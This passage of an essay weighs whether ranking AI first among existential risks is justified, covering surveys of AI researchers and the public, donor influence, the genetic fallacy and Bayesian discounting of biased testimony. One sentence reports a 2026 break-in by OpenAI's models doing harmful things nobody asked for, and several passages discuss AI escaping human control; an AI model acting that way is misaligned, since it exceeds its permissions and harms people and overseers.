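Hinton and Bengio also signed the Center for AI Safety's statement at the end of that month, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, the statement called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war".

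The signatories put AI in the same class as the other two dangers, not above them. Someone who thought nuclear war ten times as likely as an AI catastrophe could honestly have signed the statement. It is good evidence that concern about AI had spread to eminent scientists, but almost no evidence that they ranked AI first. Most surveys since then have the same limitation, because their questions cover only AI.

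### What AI researchers answer

The community itself began the surveys of AI researchers. Müller and Bostrom ran one from FHI in 2012 and 2013 and reported it in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). AI Impacts, a group in Berkeley, has since run a larger series. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. In that survey, conducted in the autumn of 2023, they gave each respondent one of three versions, chosen at random, of a question about the probability of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

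| Cause named in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high figures. The last row should not be higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI could cause extinction. The wording of the last question apparently made the danger more vivid. Grace and colleagues warn about this problem and cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million, depending on how the researchers asked. Estimates fell sharply when people first saw examples of other very unlikely events. The 5% therefore shows that many AI researchers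 did not dismiss the danger, but it is a poor measure of how large they thought it was.

People have also questioned who answered the survey. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the AI researcher Thomas Dietterich declined to take part because he objected to how the organisers framed their questions. If many sceptics did the same, the survey would overstate concern. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an extreme case of self-selection at a public discussion at Harvard, where the audience gave a median of about 50% before the event began.

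Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, answered this objection well. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so most people did not know they would be asked about extinction. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. Most importantly, the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Enthusiasts for AI safety therefore did not produce the result. But people who have hardly considered a question are not good judges of it either, and some of them may have written 5% to mean "unlikely".

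A survey of AI researchers in the summer of 2024 gave a very different impression. It was run by a University College London team that criticised the AI Impacts survey for treating researchers as forecasters. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked researchers to write down the one thing that most worried them about AI. Only 3.4% of the 3,718 answers concerned existential risk. Including the separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%) brings the share to at most 8.4%. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, and 87% of respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

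The two teams' methods also differ in quality. By Grace's count, 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took its survey, compared with 4% for the London survey. O'Donovan and colleagues report a 7.6% response rate for the London survey, counting everyone who started the questionnaire.

Both results could still be accurate. A researcher may put the chance of extinction at 5%, feel almost certain that AI will spread false information, and name false information as the bigger worry. A longtermist with the same estimates would probably name extinction. Part of the disagreement between the community and other AI researchers may therefore be about how much extra weight extinction deserves.

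Neither survey asked researchers to rank AI against nuclear war or pandemics. AI Impacts did ask about the problem of giving advanced AI the right goals. Just over half of respondents called it very important or among the most important problems in their field, but in general they did not think it more valuable to work on than other problems in AI. The dangers can also overlap. In answer to a separate question, 73% thought AI helping dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses deserved substantial or extreme concern.

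Opinion seems to have moved since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. In a 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% of respondents said a slower pace would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38% chose a faster one. The questions and respondents differ, so the size of the change is uncertain. Researchers who want to slow AI down may also still think nuclear war is the greater danger.

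### What the public fears

Polls of the public are useful because most respondents have never worked in computing or read LessWrong. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five recent American polls that recruited people at random, leaving out internet panels that anyone can join. In all five, more people were negative about AI than positive. In the Pew Research Center's poll, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% more excited than concerned, a ratio of more than five to one. The ratio was about two to one in 2021, before ChatGPT.

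Roser also cites a September 2026 poll, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 38% of Americans were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI could threaten human survival. In another poll that month, about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

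These figures show that people other than programmers and their friends can find the danger plausible. They don't show how probable people think it is, because a person who puts the chance at 1% might reasonably answer "somewhat concerned". The community's ranking depends heavily on AI systems that pursue their own goals, but most of the public worry more about misuse. When Quinnipiac University Poll asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

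Few polls ask people to compare AI with other threats. In 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research group within effective altruism, asked American adults to pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a short list. Nuclear war was by far the most common answer, and very few picked AI. People may answer differently after the news of 2026, but there is no good evidence that the public has come to rank AI first.

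### Did the agreement come from money or from companies?

Outsiders' agreement is much weaker evidence if the community paid to produce it, and Weiss-Blatt's figures show that donors spent heavily on groups that spread the idea. A voter who worries about extinction in 2026 may never have heard of Bostrom but still be repeating an argument that reached the news through a donor's grant.

Some of the survey evidence also depended on donors. Grace denies that her team had a reason to please them, since money for such work had been easy to find and much of it went on $50 payments to respondents. This is a fair reply to a charge of dishonesty, but easy funding for a survey about AI is what we would expect if funding was selective. Equally well-funded surveys of virologists might have produced equally striking headlines about engineered pandemics.

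AI companies are another possible source. If investors believe a company's product could overpower humanity, they may also believe it will be worth a lot of money. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, rejected this explanation. In a post quoted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone and that this is "not a marketing stunt". By his account, many executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they were advertising.

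Another Anthropic researcher then put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). In a Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% of respondents said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so the public's fear does not seem to come from trust in the industry.

Even sincere warnings from inside these companies do little to test the sociological explanation, because people who already fear AI may choose to work at Anthropic, and some of its founders came from the circle around Open Philanthropy. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Christiano understands the technology very well, but he was advising Open Philanthropy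 by 2017, so he cannot count as an outsider who came to agree.

The AI researchers in the surveys are more independent of the community, but they share the computing background that critics distrust. If people in computing overrate the importance of computers, finding 2,778 more of them who take the danger seriously does not rebut the critics. The profession's long indifference is better evidence against them, because a bias from training in computing should have affected researchers all along. Instead, the profession ignored the argument for years and took it more seriously as AI improved.

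### What Matthews took back

Matthews is a more interesting convert because he was a journalist and had made the charge himself. In an April 2026 essay, he wrote that it was "extremely, extremely obvious" that he had been wrong in 2015 to fear that a speculative technology was distracting the movement from poor people and animals.

Matthews recalled three people he had met at the 2015 conference. Chris Olah later helped found Anthropic and the study of what happens inside neural networks. Amanda Askell now shapes the personality of Anthropic's Claude models, and Buck Shlegeris founded the safety group Redwood Research. At the time, Matthews thought they were making a bad bet with their careers, but he now thinks it paid off spectacularly.

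He had been sceptical partly because computer scientists were not issuing joint statements and insurers were not preparing for a shock, as he assumed they would if the danger were real. He now thinks such institutions are worse at prediction than he had believed, or less interested in it. Karnofsky had reached much the same conclusion ten years earlier.

Matthews concedes that AI has proved hugely important and improved quickly, and that he should have been open to both possibilities. He says he is not claiming that he should have adopted these people's exact view of AI's dangers or of its place among other causes. Two of them, Askell and Shlegeris, had not yet moved to AI safety full time in 2015.

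Matthews does now trust the community's predictions much more, citing its forecasts of AI's capabilities and the industry's growth. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, projected in 2024 that companies would invest $520 billion in AI infrastructure in 2026, and Matthews thought they were on course for $650–700 billion. Matthews still doubts some of the community's bolder predictions, such as economic growth of 30% a year.

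His job at Coefficient Giving gives him a reason to think well of the community, but he may also have taken it because he had changed his mind. Anyone can check his admission that AI progressed faster than he expected, so readers don't have to rely on his honesty for that.

Some readers of the essay thought he had conceded too much. One accepted that the community had been right about AI's progress but saw little evidence that it had made AI safer, arguing that the companies would have studied their own models anyway because customers want reliable products. Another suggested that the community may have done harm by helping to start the race it feared, since it had introduced DeepMind's founders to an investor and encouraged the creation of OpenAI. A defender replied that the movement had supplied staff for government safety institutes and independent testing groups, and that nobody could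 point to a prevented disaster because AI was not yet capable of causing one.

The first reader also doubted that the community deserved credit for spreading the idea, since the public had already learned to fear intelligent machines from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*. If that is right, donors' money explains less of the poll results. But many people may then have got their fear from films, in which case their agreement adds no support to the arguments.

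### Right about progress, right about danger

The community's success in predicting progress is hard to dispute. In 2023 the AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. It did so in less than three years, when about 10,000 OpenAI agents found a solution to one of the prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid flow, in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in September 2026 in *Why would you ruin your career?* An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

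The best models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and this too came sooner than many specialists expected. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert in the spring of 2026 did not expect AI to succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks until 2030. The superforecasters expected this sooner, in 2028, and the public later, in 2037.

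Besides progress in AI, the case for ranking AI first requires that powerful AI would probably escape human control, that this would kill or permanently disempower humanity, and that the total danger exceeds that from pathogens or nuclear weapons. Someone can correctly predict a technology's growth and still misjudge its harm. People who predicted in 1950 that air travel would expand enormously were right, but deaths did not rise in proportion because flying became much safer. Defenders answer that airlines learned from crashes, and that nobody could learn from a catastrophe that left no survivors.

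Rapid progress in AI can change how someone ranks existential risks without changing their opinion of how dangerous superintelligence would be. Suppose that in 2015 a reader put the chance of superintelligence arriving this century at 10%, and the chance that it would then cause an existential catastrophe at 20%. Multiplying these gives a risk of 2%, which is lower than the 3% the reader gave engineered pandemics. If rapid progress then persuaded the reader that superintelligence was 80% likely, the risk from AI would rise to 16% and rank first, with the 20% estimate unchanged.

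Suppose a second reader agrees with the first about everything except the danger, and thinks a superintelligence would have only a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The same progress raises this reader's estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 0.8%, still well below pandemics. Both readers have learned that the community was right about progress, but they still disagree about which danger is greatest. Better AI might also help terrorists design pathogens, which would raise the estimated risk of pandemics too.

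Evidence about how AI systems behave bears more directly on the disputed number. The break-in by OpenAI's models in July 2026 showed that capable systems can do harmful things nobody asked them to do. That makes the second reader's 1% harder to defend, but the break-in does not show that a future system would try to kill everyone or that it would succeed.

Some well-informed people remain unconvinced that AI is a greater danger than the others. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters how much of the world's catastrophic risk comes from AI. Those who gave AI a smaller share denied that it is "entangled with everything" and regarded the main non-AI dangers as substantial in their own right, according to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

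## Whether the origin of a belief counts against it

How dangerous a superintelligence would be does not depend on who first funded work on the risk. Even if the critics are right that software fortunes kept the Singularity Institute and FHI open, that people who liked computers joined them, and that nobody would have ranked AI first without that money and those people, this history would not change whether AI is the greatest existential risk.

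Someone who rejects a belief merely because of where it came from commits the genetic fallacy. *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (2021), on the Blog of the APA, credits the term to the philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel. It gives the example of arguing against smoking bans by pointing to their history in Nazi Germany. The argument fails because overwhelming evidence shows that smoking is harmful, and researchers would have found that evidence even if the Nazi party had never existed.

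Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, gives the example of a politician who adopts a position on gun control only because of a study predicting that she will otherwise lose the election. Her motive does not make the position wrong. If the position had instead lost her campaign donations, we might admire her for taking it, but that would not make it right. The same caution applies to the Singularity Institute's break with Thiel, since an unprofitable opinion can still be mistaken.

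### Losing a reason to believe

Even so, a belief's origin can matter. Suppose a friend tells you it is raining. If you look out and see a dry street, you have evidence that your friend is wrong. If you learn instead that your friend has not looked outside since breakfast, you lose your reason to believe it is raining, but it may still be raining. Philosophers say the dry street "rebuts" the belief and the news about your friend "undercuts" it.

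Facts about donors and founders' degrees can undermine the justification for ranking AI first among existential risks, but they cannot show that the ranking is wrong. A critic who uses them is making a debunking argument, which claims that a belief is unjustified because its cause has no connection with its truth.

Klement explains why such arguments seldom prove a belief false. A belief formed by a method that is usually right is probably true. It does not follow that a belief formed by a bad method is probably false, since a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random is right half the time. To prove a belief false from its origin alone, a critic would have to show that it came from a method that is wrong more often than right. Klement calls such methods "anti-reliable" and thinks they are rare.

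Someone who picks one of Bostrom's five leading causes of extinction at random has only a one in five chance of naming the greatest. A person who discovers that all their reasons for putting AI first were worthless should therefore stop believing that AI is the greatest risk, but they would have no grounds for ranking it below the other four either.

Yudkowsky himself defends asking where beliefs come from. In *The Genetic Fallacy*, he writes that we trust a move the chess computer Deep Blue suggests because we understand how the program searches for moves, although we cannot check the search ourselves. Most people also cannot check an expert's claims about superintelligence, so they too have to consider how the expert reached them.

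The philosopher Roger White examined the general challenge in a 2010 essay, "You Just Believe That Because…". He distinguished explanations that show a belief never had any justification from explanations that take away a justification the person had. For example, a student who put AI first to please a friend never had a good reason, while one who trusted the researchers at FHI did, but may lose some of it on learning how the institute chose its staff. White doubted, however, that a belief's history does much to undermine it by itself, and thought we should often be troubled instead by the fact that equally capable people disagree.

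### The twin at the other institute

In *Paradoxes of Conviction*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen describes growing up among communists in Montreal and wonders how he can keep his egalitarian beliefs, knowing that he holds them because of his upbringing. He imagines identical twins separated at birth, one raised as a Presbyterian and the other as a Catholic. Each has heard the other's arguments and can answer them, but then realises that if they had swapped homes, they would almost certainly have swapped religions too.

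Cohen found the same problem in abstract philosophy. In 1961 he chose to study at Oxford instead of Harvard, mainly because moving to Europe seemed more exciting. Oxford taught him to separate statements that are true by definition, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", from statements that depend on facts about the world. W. V. O. Quine, Harvard's leading philosopher, denied this distinction. Cohen studied Quine's arguments carefully and rejected them. But most people of his generation who had gone to Harvard accepted them, and he could not believe this was an accident.

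Cohen argued that it is irrational to prefer a belief to its rival unless you can justifiably think your grounds are better than the other side's. Many people can see that their grounds are no better and that only their upbringing differs, so by this argument their beliefs are irrational. Cohen was not sure the argument was sound, and Boot rejects it as fallacious in an essay also called *Paradoxes of Conviction*.

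Even if the argument from a belief's origin is sound, it does not apply to anyone who can point to better evidence for the belief. For example, someone raised to believe the Earth is round might have believed it was flat if raised in another home, but still has overwhelming evidence that it is round.

Suppose one twin works at MIRI for ten years and ranks AI first, while the other spends those years at a biosecurity institute and ranks engineered pandemics first. The MIRI twin can't settle the matter by citing her deep knowledge of the AI literature, because her sister knows the biosecurity literature just as well. She needs a reason that would persuade someone from neither institute. One possible reason is that the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament also ranked AI first as a cause of extinction.

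### True beliefs have social causes too

In *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976), the sociologist David Bloor rejected the choice between sociology and arguments that critics and defenders often treat as necessary. The book set out what he called the strong programme for studying scientific knowledge, including a symmetry principle requiring that "the same types of cause would explain, say, true and false beliefs". According to *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"*, sociologists of science widely accept this principle.

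The belief that smoking causes cancer is true, but a historian could not explain why the public holds it without mentioning salaries and trust. Universities paid epidemiologists to study the question, journals published their results, doctors trusted the journals, and governments printed warnings on cigarette packets.

Any full history of how AI came to be ranked first among existential risks would likewise have to include Martin's gift, the transhumanist mailing lists and Karnofsky's shared house, whether or not AI is the greatest danger. It would also have to include arguments, since reading one can change a person's mind.

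Even if money and membership helped put AI first, the strength of the arguments may also have played a part. To rule that out, a critic would have to show that weak arguments would have done just as well with the same donors and recruits.

In an interview with Briatte (2007), Bloor described relativism as the rejection of absolutism, meaning that scientific claims cannot amount to absolute knowledge. This is more modest than the view some readers attribute to him, that no belief is better than any other. The philosopher Karyn Freedman (2005) thinks symmetry goes too far. She argues that we should not put a belief formed by following well-established standards of reasoning in the same class as one formed without any thought of them. She would replace symmetry with a principle that recognises different kinds of cause.

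Her objection suggests that a better way to examine a donor's influence is to ask whether it helps expose errors. A donor can pay for a researcher who looks for mistakes or for one who repeats what colleagues say. Open Philanthropy's search for sceptical AI researchers before 2016 and Karnofsky's friendship with Beckstead were both social processes, but the search was more likely to expose an error.

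### How much a biased community's opinion is worth

Simple arithmetic shows how far bias should lower a reader's confidence. Suppose a reader starts with a credence (a degree of belief) of 30% that AI is the greatest existential risk. Suppose also that a community that studies such risks would endorse this claim 90% of the time if it were true. If it were false, an unbiased community would endorse it 20% of the time, and a community biased towards AI would endorse it 60% of the time. These figures are illustrative and are not estimates for the real community.

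The chance that the claim is true and the community endorses it is 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27. The chance that the claim is false and an unbiased community endorses it is 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14. A reader who hears the endorsement can rule out the cases without one, so the reader's credence in the claim becomes 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14), or about 66%. With a biased community, the chance of a mistaken endorsement is 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42, and the credence becomes 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.42), or about 39%.

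| What the reader believes about the community | How often it would endorse the claim if false | Credence after its endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 20% | 66% |
| Equally likely to be biased or unbiased | 40% | 49% |
| Biased | 60% | 39% |
| Endorses the claim just as often whether true or false | 90% | 30% |

A reader who trusted the community and then discovered its bias should lower their credence in the claim from 66% to 39%, which is still above the 30% they started with. The bias weakens the community's testimony but doesn't refute the claim. If the endorsement were worthless as evidence, the reader would return to 30%. Their credence should fall below that only if the community endorsed the claim more often when it was false than when it was true, as Klement's anti-reliable methods would.

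The starting figure may be a bigger problem than the calculation. A reader who arrived at 30% by reading the community's books has already absorbed some of its bias, and discounting the later endorsement will not remove it.

### When every argument checks out

A reader who ignores everyone's opinions and checks the arguments one at a time can still be misled by missing arguments. Suppose there are ten good reasons for putting AI first and ten equally good reasons against it. Hundreds of people look for reasons in favour and find nine, while a few look for reasons against and find three. The reader checks all twelve, finds no mistakes and concludes that the case for putting AI first is much stronger.

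Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who had been involved in a rationality camp for young people, wrote in a January 2023 essay on the EA Forum that a small, intelligent community had spent a great deal of time on arguments that advanced AI is dangerous. He thought no community had worked as hard on arguments against that view.

Sempere quoted a colleague from his forecasting group, Samotsvety, who compared the situation to Christian apologetics. Far more people work full time defending Christianity than attacking it, so an inquirer finds prepared answers to all the usual objections. The colleague added that this does not show the view is wrong, since defenders of evolution had once prepared similar answers to creationists.

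People who find a claim absurd rarely spend years refuting it. A neuroscientist who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy will probably go back to neuroscience. If AI researchers press her for objections, she may give poor ones because she has never needed to develop them. Sempere's colleagues suspected that this might leave the best case for scepticism unwritten.

The economist Philip Trammell, quoted in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025), described how this could make a community too confident. People hear a first round of arguments, and those who find them weak leave. The rest hear a second round, and so on, until nearly everyone who knows the subject well believes the claim, whether or not it is true.

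If 1,000 people hear a case with four steps, and 40% of those still listening reject each step and leave, about 130 people will remain at the end, all of whom believe the conclusion. They can truthfully say that everyone who has heard the whole case accepts it, even though about 870 people were not convinced. They can also say that most people who heard any particular step accepted it, which makes each sceptic's objection look eccentric.

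A commenter called Raemon replied that he had become more confident after reading critics of AI risk over four years and finding that they failed to address the main points, not simply by counting believers. Noosphere89 agreed that poor replies from critics are some evidence for a claim, but thought selection effects were usually so strong that readers could learn only a little from the state of the argument.

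Readers' opinions can depend on which arguments they see. AI Impacts informally surveyed Americans on their responses to arguments about AI risk. A commenter on the results noted that adding counterarguments reversed the direction of the effect, and suggested that future surveys add a response to each counterargument, which might reverse it again.

One way to reduce the filtering is to pay people to keep listening. The Forecasting Research Institute came close to this when it had sceptics spend eight weeks on the arguments. Their median estimate barely moved, but the institute had chosen them for their scepticism. The superforecasters in its earlier tournament are a fairer test, and they ranked AI first without sharing the specialists' alarm. Filtering may therefore explain much of that alarm, but it explains the ranking of the risks less well.

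Sempere's own estimate fits that reading. He thought people who put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 80% or more were probably wrong. He put it at about 10%, the same as Ord's figure for a longer period. His doubts made him slightly more concerned about other risks and more interested in measures such as bunkers, which could help in many kinds of disaster. He also worried that distrusting the community's arguments so much might have made it impossible for anyone to change his mind.

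A valid mathematical proof doesn't have this problem, because it settles the question no matter how many people looked for a proof of the opposite. The case for ranking AI first among existential risks depends on judgements about probability, which a single overlooked consideration could change.

### The opera lover's problem

Gregory Lewis, who worked in medicine, discussed a related warning sign in *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* (2016). He imagined Oliver, who argues that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor says she cares about human welfare, Oliver tells her that giving to the opera is best for that too. The best option by one standard is seldom the best by another, so Eleanor has reason to suspect that Oliver started with the opera and looked for reasons afterwards.

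Lewis accepted that concluding Oliver was wrong would be a genetic fallacy. But he thought Eleanor should discount Oliver's case, because an enthusiast will probably leave out the other side. He recommended the same approach to a Christian apologist whose arguments seem persuasive.

When *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* appeared on LessWrong, a reader applied its argument to the site. Yudkowsky had helped create LessWrong partly to convince people that safe AI research was the best use of their money, and much of the site's reasoning seemed to reach that conclusion wherever it started. The reader found this suspicious, without necessarily disagreeing with the conclusion.

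Lewis noted that a coincidence is less surprising when there are few alternatives. If a community picked its favourite from Bostrom's five leading risks for reasons unrelated to danger, it would still pick the greatest risk one time in five. The coincidence is much more surprising if the alternatives include every problem in the world.

Lewis also looked at whether people change their behaviour when they accept a new argument. Oliver keeps giving to the opera whatever Eleanor tells him. But Ord shifted his focus from global poverty to existential risk, so Lewis's warning does not fit him well. It better fits people who already loved computers and then concluded that computers mattered most.

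Oliver might answer that opera lovers know things that others do not. Lewis suggested checking whether such insiders make better predictions on related subjects. The community has made better predictions about AI's progress, but that does not settle whether it is right about the danger.

Lewis also proposed comparing people who encountered the ideas in different orders. If people who loved opera before they thought about welfare were more likely to agree with Oliver than people who thought about welfare first, that would suggest bias on one side or the other. The surveys of LessWrong readers lack the dates this comparison would need.

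Movement between causes is also hard to interpret. Lewis had the impression that more effective altruists switched their focus from global poverty to the far future than the other way, and that those who cared about the far future were better informed. Good arguments for the far future would explain this, but the same pattern could appear even if those arguments were worse, because almost everyone hears about poverty first and well-informed people are more likely to come across unusual causes.

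### The same test for the critics

Bloor required his kind of explanation to be reflexive, meaning that sociologists must be willing to explain their own beliefs in the same way. People who dispute ranking AI first among existential risks also have jobs, friends and funders that could help explain their beliefs.

Gebru's institute studies the harm AI does now, and foundations that want such research have little reason to support people who think extinction matters more. Authors who attack Silicon Valley need readers who enjoy the attack. A political scientist, trained to look for interests and institutions, may overrate a social explanation, just as a programmer may overrate the power of computers.

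Other critics have money at stake in the AI industry. Nick Clegg was a senior executive at Meta, which was building advanced AI, when he argued that talk of extinction distracts from present problems. Marc Andreessen invests in technology companies, and strict regulation could make his investments less valuable. These interests do not make their arguments wrong, just as Moskovitz's Facebook fortune does not make Bostrom's wrong.

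Defenders of the concern about AI also try to discredit their opponents' beliefs by explaining where they come from. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy 2021) compares doubts about AI risk with other kinds of scientific scepticism, analyses their "root causes" and suggests ways to reduce them among AI researchers. A sceptic could describe Yampolskiy's own belief in the same terms. Lewis warned that accusations of bias are easy to return and soon become personal.

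Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, examines how often people can rationally keep a belief by attributing bias to those who disagree. To do so rationally in this debate, one side would need evidence that its opponents are more biased than it is, which a list of the opponents' funders does not provide.

The earlier figures show what happens when the two sides are equally biased. Suppose the biased critics reject the claim that AI ranks first among existential risks 90% of the time if it is false and 60% of the time if it is true. A reader who starts out 30% confident in the claim and hears only from these critics should fall to about 22%. If the critics were unbiased and rejected the claim only 20% of the time when it is true, the reader should fall to about 9%. A reader who hears from both the biased community and the biased critics, and has no reason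 to think their mistakes are connected, should stay at 30%.

People's biases are unlikely to be equally strong. An AI executive who dismisses the danger has more to lose from regulation than a philosopher who dismisses it, and a researcher whose salary depends on AI safety grants has more to lose from scepticism than a superforecaster. Readers should decide separately how much to discount each person's testimony, including that of people they agree with.
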